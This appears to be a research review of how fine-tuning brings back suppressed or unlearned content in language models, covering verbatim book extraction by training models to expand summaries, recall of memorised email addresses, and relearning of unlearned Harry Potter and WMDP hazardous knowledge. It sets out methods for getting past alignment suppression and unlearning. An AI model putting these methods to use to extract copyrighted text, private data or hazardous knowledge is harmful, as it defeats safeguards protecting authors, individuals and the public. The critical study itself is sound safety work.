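Liu and colleagues cite this work and *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) as evidence of an effect similar to their own. But Goel and colleagues tested whether an assistant with access to a user's emails, files or past conversations reveals that information only when appropriate. They explicitly distinguish this from the recovery of training data.

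A controlled experiment used two sets of replies to the same 3,000 office requests. In one set the assistant asked permission before using information from elsewhere, and in the other it used the information without asking. Training on the second set reduced accuracy on a test of privacy judgement by an average of 70.2 percent of its starting value, while training on the first reduced it by less than 1.5 percent. With existing datasets, the drops were 20 to 24 percent for emotional conversations, 17 to 19 percent for customer support and 1.7 percent for school mathematics. The models had generalised a habit that fine-tuning reinforced. The information they revealed was already in their context, so they did not need to recall any of it from pretraining.

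### Imitating an author

Fine-tuning can also change how a model writes without making it recite anything. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers came from US graduate programmes in creative writing. Writers and models received the same instructions: 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

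The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. They then trained each copy to write the excerpts from their descriptions and the author's name. They excluded the original passages that the writers and models had to recreate in the tests.

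Readers saw a human and a machine passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

The study reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability p, the ratio compares the odds for the machine with the odds for the human:

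[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]².

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the machine in about 74 percent of pairs.

| Readers and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Machine chosen | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Machine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
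| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

*Reader preferences from Chakrabarty and colleagues. The percentages for prompting follow from the odds ratios.*

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, describe the same task, also with 28 expert judges, but report wider margins. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of cases when the model was prompted, and the machine's in 62 percent after fine-tuning. The figures probably differ because they decided each pair by a majority of three experts. If each expert independently prefers the human passage 73 or 74 percent of the time, a majority will prefer it about 83 percent of the time. The two papers appear to use the same expert judgements, so the second is not an independent replication.

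Software for detecting machine-written text separated the prompted passages from the fine-tuned models' passages even more sharply than the readers did. One detector, Pangram, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages, 3 percent of those from the fine-tuned models, and none of the human ones. A second, GPTZero, flagged 91 percent of the prompted passages and none from the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers chose a passage less often the more machine-like Pangram rated it. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of that link. After fine-tuning it accounted for 1.3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

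The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. These differences can hardly explain a fall from 97 to 3 percent, but they make the exact size of the readers' shift less certain.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap between the machine passages and the authors' originals. Liu and colleagues got long runs of verbatim text from nearly the same kind of training pairs. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues drew 100 completions for each passage and compared them with the whole book, while Chakrabarty and colleagues used one passage per author.

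### Returning to an old style or learning a new one

The change in prose could be another case of reactivation, in which fine-tuning on novels removed the assistant's polite, cliché-ridden voice. This would explain why readers' preference for the fine-tuned models did not depend on how much the author had written. A model learning a style from scratch should benefit from more examples. But even the smallest training set had roughly 0.9 million tokens, estimated from the cost of training, so every model may have had enough text to learn the style.

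The style scores seem at first to support the opposite conclusion. Readers compared each passage with the author's original, and a general return to human-sounding prose would not make a passage resemble Salman Rushdie's in particular. But GPT-4o was very probably trained on Rushdie's work. It may already have been able to imitate him, and fine-tuning may only have made that ability easier to elicit. All 30 authors are well known, so none is equivalent to the late Gutenberg additions in the study by Ma and colleagues.

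A base model would help show whether fine-tuning restored the style or taught it, but OpenAI has not released one for GPT-4o. With an open model, researchers could compare the base version, the aligned version and the aligned version after fine-tuning on one author, as Liu and colleagues did for recall with Llama-3.1-405B. They could ask all three for the same passages and measure detection rates, clichés and similarity to the author. If the base model already imitated the author well and detectors rarely flagged its text, fine-tuning would largely have restored the style. If detectors rarely flagged its text but it imitated the author badly, fine-tuning would have restored human-sounding prose and taught the likeness to the author. If it did badly on both, fine-tuning would have taught the model most of what readers noticed.

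Base models follow instructions poorly, so such a test would have to present its request as a text to continue. Detectors built to recognise chatbot text might also fail to flag a base model's output for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Two further checks would not need a base model. One is to fine-tune on an author who first published after the model's training cutoff. If the model imitated this author as well as the famous ones, it must have learned the style from the new text. The other is to fine-tune on one author and ask for imitations of another. If training on Rushdie also made imitations of Margaret Atwood more faithful, the improvement could not have come from new examples of Atwood's prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested each model only on the author it was fine-tuned on.

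### Recovery without human prose

The evidence that the content was still in the model is much stronger for recall. The late Gutenberg books provide one control, and *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct one, using small models that had learned links between names and email addresses and then partly lost the ability to produce the addresses during further training on Wikipedia text. After another round of fine-tuning, one of these models produced 63 percent of the addresses, up from 42 percent. Applying the same weight change to a matched model that had never seen the addresses gave no gain. The fine-tuning data had not supplied the answers, so the gain depended on earlier exposure.

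The models had generated that fine-tuning data themselves, so recovery does not require human-written text. However, the generated examples had the same form as the hidden ones, a name paired with an address, and some of what returned may have been the general pattern of the addresses. Recovery was much weaker when the researchers used random pairings with no pattern, and also after deliberate unlearning.

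Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used training data even less like human prose. They trained three models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 short factual questions, such as when a little-known person was born, rewarding correct answers instead of providing text to imitate. None of the questions contained personal addresses. The researchers then asked the models for 200 real Enron addresses, excluding any that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name. Recall rose from 15.5 to 37.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.5 to 5.0 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

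Recall of 100 invented addresses stayed at zero, so the models were not just guessing more freely. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often after training as before, so its gain is hard to explain by a loss of refusals at the start of replies. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and may overstate the typical gain. The training task also resembled the test, since both require a model to retrieve a rare fact about a named person, but there was no author whose style the models could have copied.

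These results concern email addresses, and recall of long passages from a novel may depend more on prose style. The recall studies that trained on human prose do not show whether it does, because their fine-tuning also gave the models a new task and used text that was probably already in the pretraining data. Any further training might have produced some of the recovery, as the elasticity account predicts. Isolating the effect of style would require training copies of the same model on the same task with equal amounts of text, varying only how that text is written.

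## Experiments that change the training text and keep the task

Liu and colleagues came closest to that experiment in their study of novels and machine-written stories. They trained copies of the same model on the same writing task, but with text from different authors, and then measured how much of an unrelated book each copy reproduced word for word. They tested three aligned models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) on 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors, ranging from prize-winning literary fiction to thrillers and memoirs.

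### Turning summaries back into prose

The researchers cut each book into passages of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage at about half its length. Each training prompt gave a summary and asked for a passage of a set length in the style of a named author. The model learned to answer with the original passage. The test prompts had the same form but used summaries from a book outside the fine-tuning data. The researchers drew 100 completions for each test prompt.

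In the within-author tests, a model was trained on some of an author's books and then wrote text from summaries of another book by the same author. These tests covered 15 authors and 30 test books. In the cross-author tests, a model was trained only on Haruki Murakami's books and then wrote text from summaries of 51 books by 32 other authors.

Most earlier methods of extracting books gave the model some of the book's text to continue. These prompts contain only summaries, but detailed ones that describe events in the original order and include, on average, 57 percent of a passage's proper nouns and 20 percent of its other substantial words. To test whether the models rebuilt the passages from these clues, Liu and colleagues compared four measures of overlap between summary and passage with the length of the longest recited run. Every correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value.

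The models also often recited the wrong passage. Among runs of more than 20 words, 39.9 percent of GPT-4o's, 21.1 percent of Gemini's and 14.3 percent of DeepSeek's came from a different part of the book than the one summarized. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A summary can hardly supply the wording of a passage it does not describe, so these words must have come from the model's weights. The wrong passages tended to be similar in meaning to the prompt, and the researchers conclude that the models store text by association.

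### How book memorization coverage works

To calculate bmc@k, one compares every completion with the whole book and finds each run of at least k consecutive matching words. One then removes any stretch of m or more words that also appears in the prompt, since the model may have copied it from there, and drops whatever is left if it is shorter than k words. The score is the share of the book's words that fall inside at least one surviving run:

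bmc@k = (number of covered words) / (number of words in the book).

Liu and colleagues set both k and m to 5 and pooled the matches from all completions.

Suppose a book consists of these 20 words: "The lamp went out at nine and nobody on the island got up to light it before the boats came." One completion contains "the lamp went out at nine and everyone slept", which matches the book's first seven words. Another contains "she got up to light it before dawn", which matches six words, from "got" to "before". A third contains "nobody on the island", but a four-word match is too short to count. The two longer matches cover 13 of the 20 words, or 65 percent.

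If the summary had also said "the lamp went out at nine", those six words would no longer count. The first run would shrink to "and", which is too short to keep. The score would fall to 6 of 20 words, or 30 percent.

Because the measure pools 100 completions, it can detect text that a model produces only occasionally. A passage that appears in 2 percent of completions has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 100, although a user who asks once would probably not see it.

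Pooling completions also joins neighbouring runs into longer ones. After training on Murakami, GPT-4o's completions together covered an unbroken stretch of 3,761 words of *The Hunger Games*, although the longest run in any one completion was 467 words.

### Separating memory from common phrases

Aligned GPT-4o averaged 7.36 percent across the 81 books before fine-tuning, and its longest run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.24 percent in the within-author tests and 48.54 percent in the cross-author tests.

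Some five-word matches occur by chance. Liu and colleagues estimated how many by comparing pairs of unrelated books, and the mean was 0.90 percent. It rose to 11.10 percent when they replaced one book in each pair with the fine-tuned models' completions for it, because 100 completions per passage offer far more chances of a match.

The aligned model's 7.36 percent is below this second floor, even though it was writing about the right book, so its score is not evidence of memory. Its style probably explains the low score. When asked for the opening of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which is plainly written, it described a garden where "old trees stand sentinels". A model fine-tuned on novels writes more like a novelist, so it will reproduce more of the everyday phrases novelists use, whether or not it remembers the book.

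Even a baseline of 11.10 percent is probably too low for the main results. It comes from completions about a different book, and a completion that follows the right plot has more chances to use the same ordinary phrases as the original. The researchers could have measured this effect directly with a book published after the models' training cutoffs, but they chose only books from before the cutoffs. The results for individual books suggest that the effect may be large.

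| Test book | Aligned GPT-4o, bmc@5 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, bmc@5 | Longest run in one completion | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.86% | 91.88% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.26% | 72.25% | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Client* | 7.71% | 47.16% | 20 words | 0 |
| *Beach Read* | 7.18% | 37.98% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Midnight's Children* | 6.03% | 22.58% | 103 words | 36 |

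*Results for five books after training on Murakami, from Liu and colleagues. The last two columns refer to the fine-tuned model.*

John Grisham's *The Client* has the median coverage score (bmc@5) of the 51 cross-author books for GPT-4o, but the model never reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of it. Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* has less than half that coverage, yet the model reproduced 36 runs of more than 20 words from it. Grisham writes plainer, faster prose than Rushdie and uses more common phrases, so bmc@5 seems to partly measure how ordinary a book's language is.

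Long runs are much better evidence of memory, but they are very unevenly distributed across books. GPT-4o produced about 9,500 runs of more than 20 words from the 51 cross-author books, and about 70 percent of them came from ten books. The median book had 44 such runs, compared with 10 in the within-author tests. The evidence that fine-tuning enables long verbatim recall is strong for books such as *Twilight* and *A Game of Thrones*, but much weaker for the seven cross-author books from which GPT-4o produced no long runs.

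The same caution applies to the agreement between models. Scores for individual books correlated at 0.90 or more between each pair of models, and the models largely covered the same words within each book. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data and compare the overlap with what randomly shuffled positions would give. But common phrases do not occur at random positions, and any model that follows the plot in ordinary English would produce many of the same phrases. Some of the agreement would therefore appear even if the models had memorised nothing.

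The length of a run also affects what one can infer about its source. The researchers searched two public collections of web text, each with around four trillion tokens, for the 50 longest runs from each book. They found no exact match, including capitals and punctuation, for about 61 percent of the runs and about 90 percent of those longer than 150 words. Since 80 of the 81 books appear in at least one of two well-known pirate collections, they take this as strong circumstantial evidence that the companies trained on complete pirated copies.

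But when they ignored capitals and punctuation, the share they could not find fell to 26 percent on average, and to about 13 percent for the runs longer than 150 words. Small differences, such as a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, therefore explain much of the high figure under exact matching, and a long passage is more likely to contain one. Most of these passages could have entered the models' training data from ordinary websites.

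### Training on the same author or a different one

Mean recovery was 35.24 percent for within-author training, which uses the test author's own books, and 48.54 percent for cross-author training, which uses Murakami's. The opposite would be expected if fine-tuning works best when the new text resembles the suppressed text. But the two groups have no test book in common, and the books in them are very different. The cross-author group includes *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games*, *The Da Vinci Code* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The within-author group consists mostly of literary novels and essays by authors such as Marilynne Robinson, Annie Proulx and Joan Didion.

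Popular books were easier to recover, as in the study by Ma and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.704 between a book's average coverage and its number of Goodreads ratings. The plainer prose of bestsellers may contribute by raising bmc@5 through common phrases, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the cross-author books also had more long runs.

Coverage can differ greatly between books by the same author, even after the same training. After training on Murakami, GPT-4o covered 72.25 percent of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, published in 1985, and 37.42 percent of its 2019 sequel, *The Testaments*. It produced 551 long runs from the first and two from the second. Because books can differ this much, a 13-point gap between two unmatched groups of books is weak evidence of which training author works better.

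One comparison holds the training set fixed. Models fine-tuned on Murakami but not on *Norwegian Wood* averaged 52.8 percent on that book and 48.54 percent on the books by other authors. No advantage from training on the same author is visible here, although a test on a single book cannot rule out a modest one.

A crossed design would remove the confound. One would train one model on author A and another on author B, then test both models on a book by each. If s(A, b) is the score on B's book after training on A, the advantage of training on the right author is

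½ [ s(A, a) + s(B, b) − s(A, b) − s(B, a) ].

The advantage of training on a book's own author can be measured with two books by taking each book's coverage after training on its own author, subtracting its coverage after training on the other author, and averaging the two differences. Because each book is compared with itself, differences in how well the model remembers the two books cancel out. Half of this test has already been run. GPT-4o covered 60.81 percent of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* after training on Ishiguro, and 38.48 percent of Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah* after training on Adichie. If exchanging the training sets gave, say, 58 and 37 percent, the advantage would be about two points, whereas results of 40 and 20 percent would put it at nearly 20.

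Liu and colleagues tested whether the results were specific to Murakami. They paired five test books with randomly chosen training authors and compared the results with those from Murakami. The bmc@5 scores differed by only 3 percent on average. The measures based on long runs differed by 15 to 21 percent, which they attribute to the greater effect of random sampling on the longest run. Within this range of authors, the choice of training author made little difference to how much text the models reproduced.

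The amount of training text showed no clear effect either. The within-author training sets ranged from 329 to 5,736 examples. Fine-tuned on 496 examples of Min Jin Lee, GPT-4o covered 41.57 percent of her other novel, while with 2,671 examples of Annie Proulx it covered 20.76 percent of *The Shipping News*. Differences between the books could hide an effect of quantity, but a few hundred passages were evidently enough to recover a good deal of text.

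Genre also mattered little. Training on Murakami's dreamlike fiction, which reached the models mostly in English translation, led GPT-4o to reproduce 68.10 percent of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, a popular history, with 844 long runs. It also recited long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*, an essay in the form of a letter. The fine-tuning text does not need to resemble the suppressed text in subject or genre. If similarity matters at all in these experiments, it must be a broader kind, such as similarity to published human prose in general.

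### Novels against machine-written stories

To find out whether any training text would have the same effect, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two training sets that raise no copyright concerns. One came from Virginia Woolf's public-domain books. The other was a random sample of 5,736 machine-written stories from SimpleStories, the same number of examples as in the Murakami set. They tested all the resulting models on one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*.

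| Model | bmc@5 | Longest run in one completion | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned GPT-4o | 6.26% | 18 words | 0 |
| GPT-4o trained on Murakami | 72.25% | 425 words | 551 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro trained on Murakami | 70.75% | 326 words | 589 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Murakami | 50.60% | 244 words | 142 |

*Recall of* The Handmaid's Tale *before fine-tuning and after training on Murakami, from Liu and colleagues.*

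Training on Woolf gave results comparable to those from Murakami for every model and measure. Training on SimpleStories gave only marginal gains in bmc@5 and almost no long runs.

The study's abstract describes this as "near-zero extraction". This is fair for the long runs but not for bmc@5, which rose from 6.26 percent. Chance matches alone give fine-tuned models a bmc@5 of about 11 percent. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, a news commentary on the study, nevertheless reports that the synthetic data produced bmc@5 scores near 0.

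The contrast is still very large, and the weaknesses of bmc@5 do not undermine it. Every condition used the same test book, so its language was equally ordinary in each, and the difference also appears in the long runs. The contrast is therefore evidence against both the elasticity account and the shallow alignment account, which predict about the same recall from either training set.

### Whether overlap with pretraining is the cause

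Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to pretraining overlap, meaning that the fine-tuning text was also in the pretraining data. They argue that Woolf's books are "almost certainly" in that data and that the machine-written stories are not.

The premise is plausible, but they did not measure it. They had already searched trillions of tokens of web text for the runs of text their models reproduced. Searching the same collections for the Woolf passages and the SimpleStories would at least have shown how much of each training set was publicly available online.

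A larger difficulty is that Woolf and SimpleStories also differ in authorship, register and sentence pattern, and the stories are much closer to what an aligned model writes unprompted. Any of these differences could produce the contrast, and comparing only two kinds of text cannot separate their effects.

"Overlap" can mean two things. One is that the model has already memorised the passages it is fine-tuned on. Suppose a passage has 400 tokens. A model that composes the passage from the summary might give each correct token a probability of 0.1, for a total loss of about 921. If it recalls the passage, it might give each token a probability of 0.9, for a total loss of about 42. Because recall lowers the loss so much, training would strongly reinforce it, and the model could then start recalling other books too. The model can't recall a story it has never seen, so training on one can only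 make it better at writing simple stories.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts* interprets the exercise as teaching a model to decode strings already stored in its weights. This would fit the study by Nasr and colleagues, in which already memorised passages had a greater effect, and the gains that Zhang and Mireshghallah got by rewarding recall of unrelated facts.

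The other meaning is that the new text resembles pretraining text in general, whether or not the model has seen it. On this view, a page of Woolf works because it reads like a novel, and training on it makes the model more likely to write as a novelist would. A page by an unknown novelist should then work just as well.

Fine-tuning on a company's unpublished manuscripts should be fairly safe if the effect requires the model to have memorised the training passages, but it would be as risky as fine-tuning on famous novels if the passages only have to read like published prose. The results for the five random training authors weakly support the second possibility, because they hardly varied even though the models had probably memorised some of these authors' books better than others. But all the authors in the study are well known, and five pairs are too few to settle the question.

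Fine-tuning on SimpleStories may have left the suppression in place because the text resembled GPT-4o's own outputs, an explanation that needs neither kind of overlap. When a model predicts the next token, the training signal on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. The signal is therefore nine times as strong for a token with a probability of 0.1 as for one with a probability of 0.9. GPT-4o-mini wrote SimpleStories, so GPT-4o may already have predicted much of the text well. Fine-tuning would then have changed GPT-4o very little.

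This explanation fits the other two models less well because OpenAI did not develop them. Still, aligned assistants from different companies often write in similar ways, and any capable model can easily predict simple stories. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring the perplexity of each training set under the aligned model and how much fine-tuning changed the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of stories and Murakami passages, but equal numbers of examples may not change a model equally.

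Another difference was that the training prompts for Murakami and Woolf named the real author, while those for SimpleStories named an invented one, "Joann Barrera". A model trained with the real names may have learned to reproduce an author's actual words when given that author's name. It could not have learned this from the invented name, because it knew nothing about Barrera. The test prompt named a real author, Margaret Atwood. Training on Woolf's passages under an invented name would show whether the name contributed to the effect.

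*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts* also notes that all the test prompts asked for a particular author's style, so the results do not show whether the models would recite books without that instruction. Someone using a fine-tuned model to draft original fiction would usually have no reason to name Atwood. The models recited passages other than the one summarised, which suggests that similar content can also trigger recall, but those prompts named the book's author too.

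### Training sets that would separate the explanations

Three more kinds of training text could distinguish the main explanations. The first is a literary novel published after the model's training cutoff, which is written by a person in a literary style but has no overlap with the pretraining data. The second is ornate machine-written fiction, which has only the literary style. The third is old children's stories, which people wrote in simple language and which have long been available online. The table shows the result expected under each explanation if it alone is correct.

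| Training text | If overlap matters | If literary language matters | If human authorship matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murakami or Woolf | High recall | High recall | High recall |
| SimpleStories | Low recall | Low recall | Low recall |
| Novel published after the cutoff | Low recall | High recall | High recall |
| Ornate machine-written fiction | Low recall | High recall | Low recall |
| Old children's stories | High recall | Low recall | High recall |

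The first two rows, which Liu and colleagues tested, are the same under all three explanations. Each of the other rows would distinguish one explanation from the other two. Results could also be mixed, since more than one property may contribute.

The recent novel would be the most informative addition because it tests the researchers' conclusion most directly. It would also separate the two meanings of overlap, since a model cannot have memorised a book written after its training data was collected. High recall after such training would show that resemblance is enough, while low recall would support the view that fine-tuning must train the model to recall text it has already memorised. The experiment should use novels by several authors, so that one unusual style does not determine the result, and none of the books should have had extracts published before the cutoff.

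Ornate machine-written fiction is hard to prepare because an aligned assistant's literary prose may be elaborate but still highly predictable to another assistant. Low recall after training on such prose could mean only that the text was too close to the model's own outputs. Models fine-tuned on particular authors might produce better material. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, detection software mostly failed to recognise passages from such models as machine-written. Researchers would first have to screen these passages for recited text, or the synthetic training set would contain pieces of real novels.

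The experiments also need more test books. *The Handmaid's Tale* is a sensible choice for detecting an effect, since GPT-4o's coverage of it after Murakami training was the seventh highest of the 51 cross-author books. But it is a literary novel, and both training sets that worked were literary. *Coraline* would be a useful counterpart because it is a plainly written children's book and GPT-4o can reproduce nearly all of it. If training on SimpleStories let GPT-4o recall *Coraline* but not *The Handmaid's Tale*, that would mean recall depends on how well the training text matches the suppressed text. Testing a history such as *Sapiens* would show whether the machine-written stories also fail to bring back nonfiction.

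Llama-3.1-405B would be a good model for these experiments. Its base and aligned weights are both public, so researchers could measure the perplexity of each training set and how far fine-tuning had moved the model back towards its base version. They could also compare training sets after each had moved the model equally far from its aligned version, instead of only after equal numbers of examples.

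## Experiments that separate topic from sentence form in the return of unlearned facts

The book experiments could not separate the effects of subject, sentence form and authorship, which are easier to control in experiments on single facts. If a model has unlearned an author's name, an experimenter can train it on new questions about the same author, or on the same kind of question about someone else, and see which brings the name back.

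### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods train the model further with part of the objective reversed. The developer supplies a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and usually a retain set, on which it should keep performing well. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) describes two problems with this method. A model that has memorised the forget set starts with gradients close to zero, so it is slow to begin forgetting. Later, the gradients can grow so large that the whole model collapses.

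Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but eases off as the model forgets. It multiplies the push on a passage s by a weight proportional to

π_now(s)^β / [π_now(s)^β + π_base(s)^β],

where π_now(s) is the probability that the model currently gives the passage, π_base(s) is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. The fraction starts at 0.5. With β = 1, it is about 0.01 once the passage has become a hundred times less probable, so the weight has shrunk to a fiftieth of its starting value. A third common method, SCRUB, trains the model to imitate its original self on the retain set and to depart from it on the forget set.

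Researchers test for benign relearning by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a relearn set that lacks the forgotten answers, then asking it for those answers.

### The case for topic

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, argued that related text "jogs" an unlearned model's memory. They trained Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter books and on questions and fan discussions about them, then made it unlearn this material. Next they fine-tuned it on part of the same material, without any sentences that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily", and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger". Relearning succeeded more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning.

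The researchers got similar results with hazardous knowledge. WMDP is a benchmark of questions about biological, chemical and computer security. After models had unlearned its biology and computing material, the researchers fine-tuned them on general paragraphs based on public web articles, none of which answered the test questions. In one case, GPT-4's average rating of the answers' quality, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

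A small experiment with lists of first names suggests that fine-tuning on one half of a strong association can restore the other half after unlearning. Researchers had Llama-2-7b memorise lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearn them. They then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so the fine-tuning data never included the pair. When the pair had occurred seven times per list, the model produced it in every test after 17 steps of fine-tuning. With three occurrences the rate was 23 percent, and with one it was zero.

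Hu, Fu and colleagues then varied the relearning text. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair in 100 percent of tests, lists of English women's names in 20 percent, and gibberish in 9 percent. They conclude that related text helps recovery. But Japanese text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair in only 9 percent, the same rate as gibberish, even though it contained the word meant to prompt the memory. The lists of women's names lacked that word but recovered the pair more often, perhaps because they had the same form as the forgotten lists.

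The most systematic evidence that topic matters comes from the benchmark *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025). *BLUR* used relearn sets at three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, the most relevant set described Harry Potter, the middle set discussed wizards and magic, and the least relevant was Lorem Ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text. *BLUR* included similar sets for WMDP and for RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. It measured recovery with ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the new answer and the original model's answer, divided by the length of the original model's answer.

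| Benchmark | After unlearning | High relevance | Medium relevance | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| RWKU | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

*ROUGE-L recall after gradient ascent and then relearning, from Hu, Kale and colleagues.*

The scores follow the order of relevance on every benchmark. The RWKU results are still odd for a theory based on topic, because the medium-relevance set was about popular car brands and did almost as well as text about films and celebrities. After unlearning with NPO, the car text did slightly better.

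### Unequal training in the benchmark

Yoon and colleagues found two flaws in this comparison. The relearn sets differed in size, and Hu, Kale and colleagues trained on each for one full pass. Larger sets therefore gave the model more updates, and this extra training might explain their advantage.

The other flaw was measuring recovery only at the end of that pass. Scores rose and fell during training, and the ranking of the sets could change from one step to the next. On WMDP after NPO, for example, the medium set overtook the most relevant one after two steps.

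Yoon and colleagues repeated the tests using the same number of steps for every set within a benchmark. They scored the model after each step and reported the highest score. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. The medium sets often came close to the most relevant ones, and on the Harry Potter benchmark even the mock-Latin filler matched both.

This makes the comparison fairer, but taking the highest of several noisy scores favours whichever condition fluctuates most. The runs were also short, with 30 steps for Harry Potter, nine for WMDP and four for RWKU. ROUGE-L recall counts ordinary words as well as facts, so a wrong answer can score well if it shares many words with the original. The new results remove much of the support for ranking texts by topic, but they do not show what drives recovery.

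### Same author or same question

Yoon and colleagues tested sentence form directly with TOFU, a set of 4,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Hu, Kale and colleagues had left TOFU out of their relearning tests because relevance is hard to grade among invented facts. Those facts are useful here because they cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data.

The researchers took a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned all 200 authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions gave details such as a birthplace and date of birth and asked for the author's name, as in "What is the full name of the author born in …?" For the author born in Kuwait City in 1956, the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the unlearned model, each on one of two relearn sets. The same-author set contained other questions about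 the forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The same-pattern set contained questions asking for the full names of authors the model had not unlearned.

They measured similarity of form with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Dividing by the length of the longer string and subtracting from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1:

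Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|).

The phrases "born in Oslo" and "born in Rome" have 12 characters each, counting spaces. Four substitutions turn "Oslo" into "Rome", so the similarity is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. "Oslo is cold" also has 12 characters and is about the same city as "born in Oslo", but turning one into the other takes eight edits, so the similarity is about 0.33.

The average similarity to the test set was 0.2349 for the same-author set and 0.4513 for the same-pattern set. Two measures based on grammar rather than letters showed a wider gap. One, which compares parse trees, gave 0.1541 and 0.5040.

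| Fine-tuning steps | Names recovered, same-author set | Names recovered, same-pattern set |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

*Results from Yoon and colleagues. A name counts as recovered only if the full name appears exactly.*

Fine-tuning on the same-pattern set also recovered more names after each of the three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). A control model that had never learned the ten authors recovered no names from either set, so the relearn sets did not reveal the answers. With only ten forgotten authors, each name changes the recovery rate by about ten percentage points, but a gap between zero and seven or eight names is too large to be due to chance.

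Topic alone clearly did very little here, even though the questions in the same-author set contained the missing names. However, those questions require the model to recall a fact about a named author, while the test requires it to produce the author's name from a birthplace and a date. The same-pattern set trains exactly this second skill. The experiment therefore changes the kind of question together with the sentence pattern, and either could explain the result.

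Two further relearn sets would separate topic from sentence form. One could contain questions about other authors' names in many different phrasings, which would keep the topic but change the sentence form. The other could keep the sentence form but change the topic, as in "What is the full name of the ship launched in Bergen on 04/02/1931?" If training on the ship questions brought back the unlearned authors' names, sentence form would be the better explanation.

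Yoon and colleagues also use similarity of form to explain the result on the earlier Harry Potter benchmark, where filler worked as well as relevant text. The three sets had nearly equal similarity to the forgotten text (0.1894, 0.1767 and 0.1818). This is weak evidence, because if mock Latin scores 0.18 against English, much of the score must come from letters that match by chance. On the other two benchmarks, the ranking by form is the same as the ranking by topic, so the scores cannot be used to choose between the two explanations.

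### Why the names came back

TOFU's answers combine fixed wording, such as "The full name of the author is", with the fact itself, such as the name. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on each part during unlearning and found that it rose faster on the fixed wording than on the names, so the model mostly learned not to start its answer with that wording.

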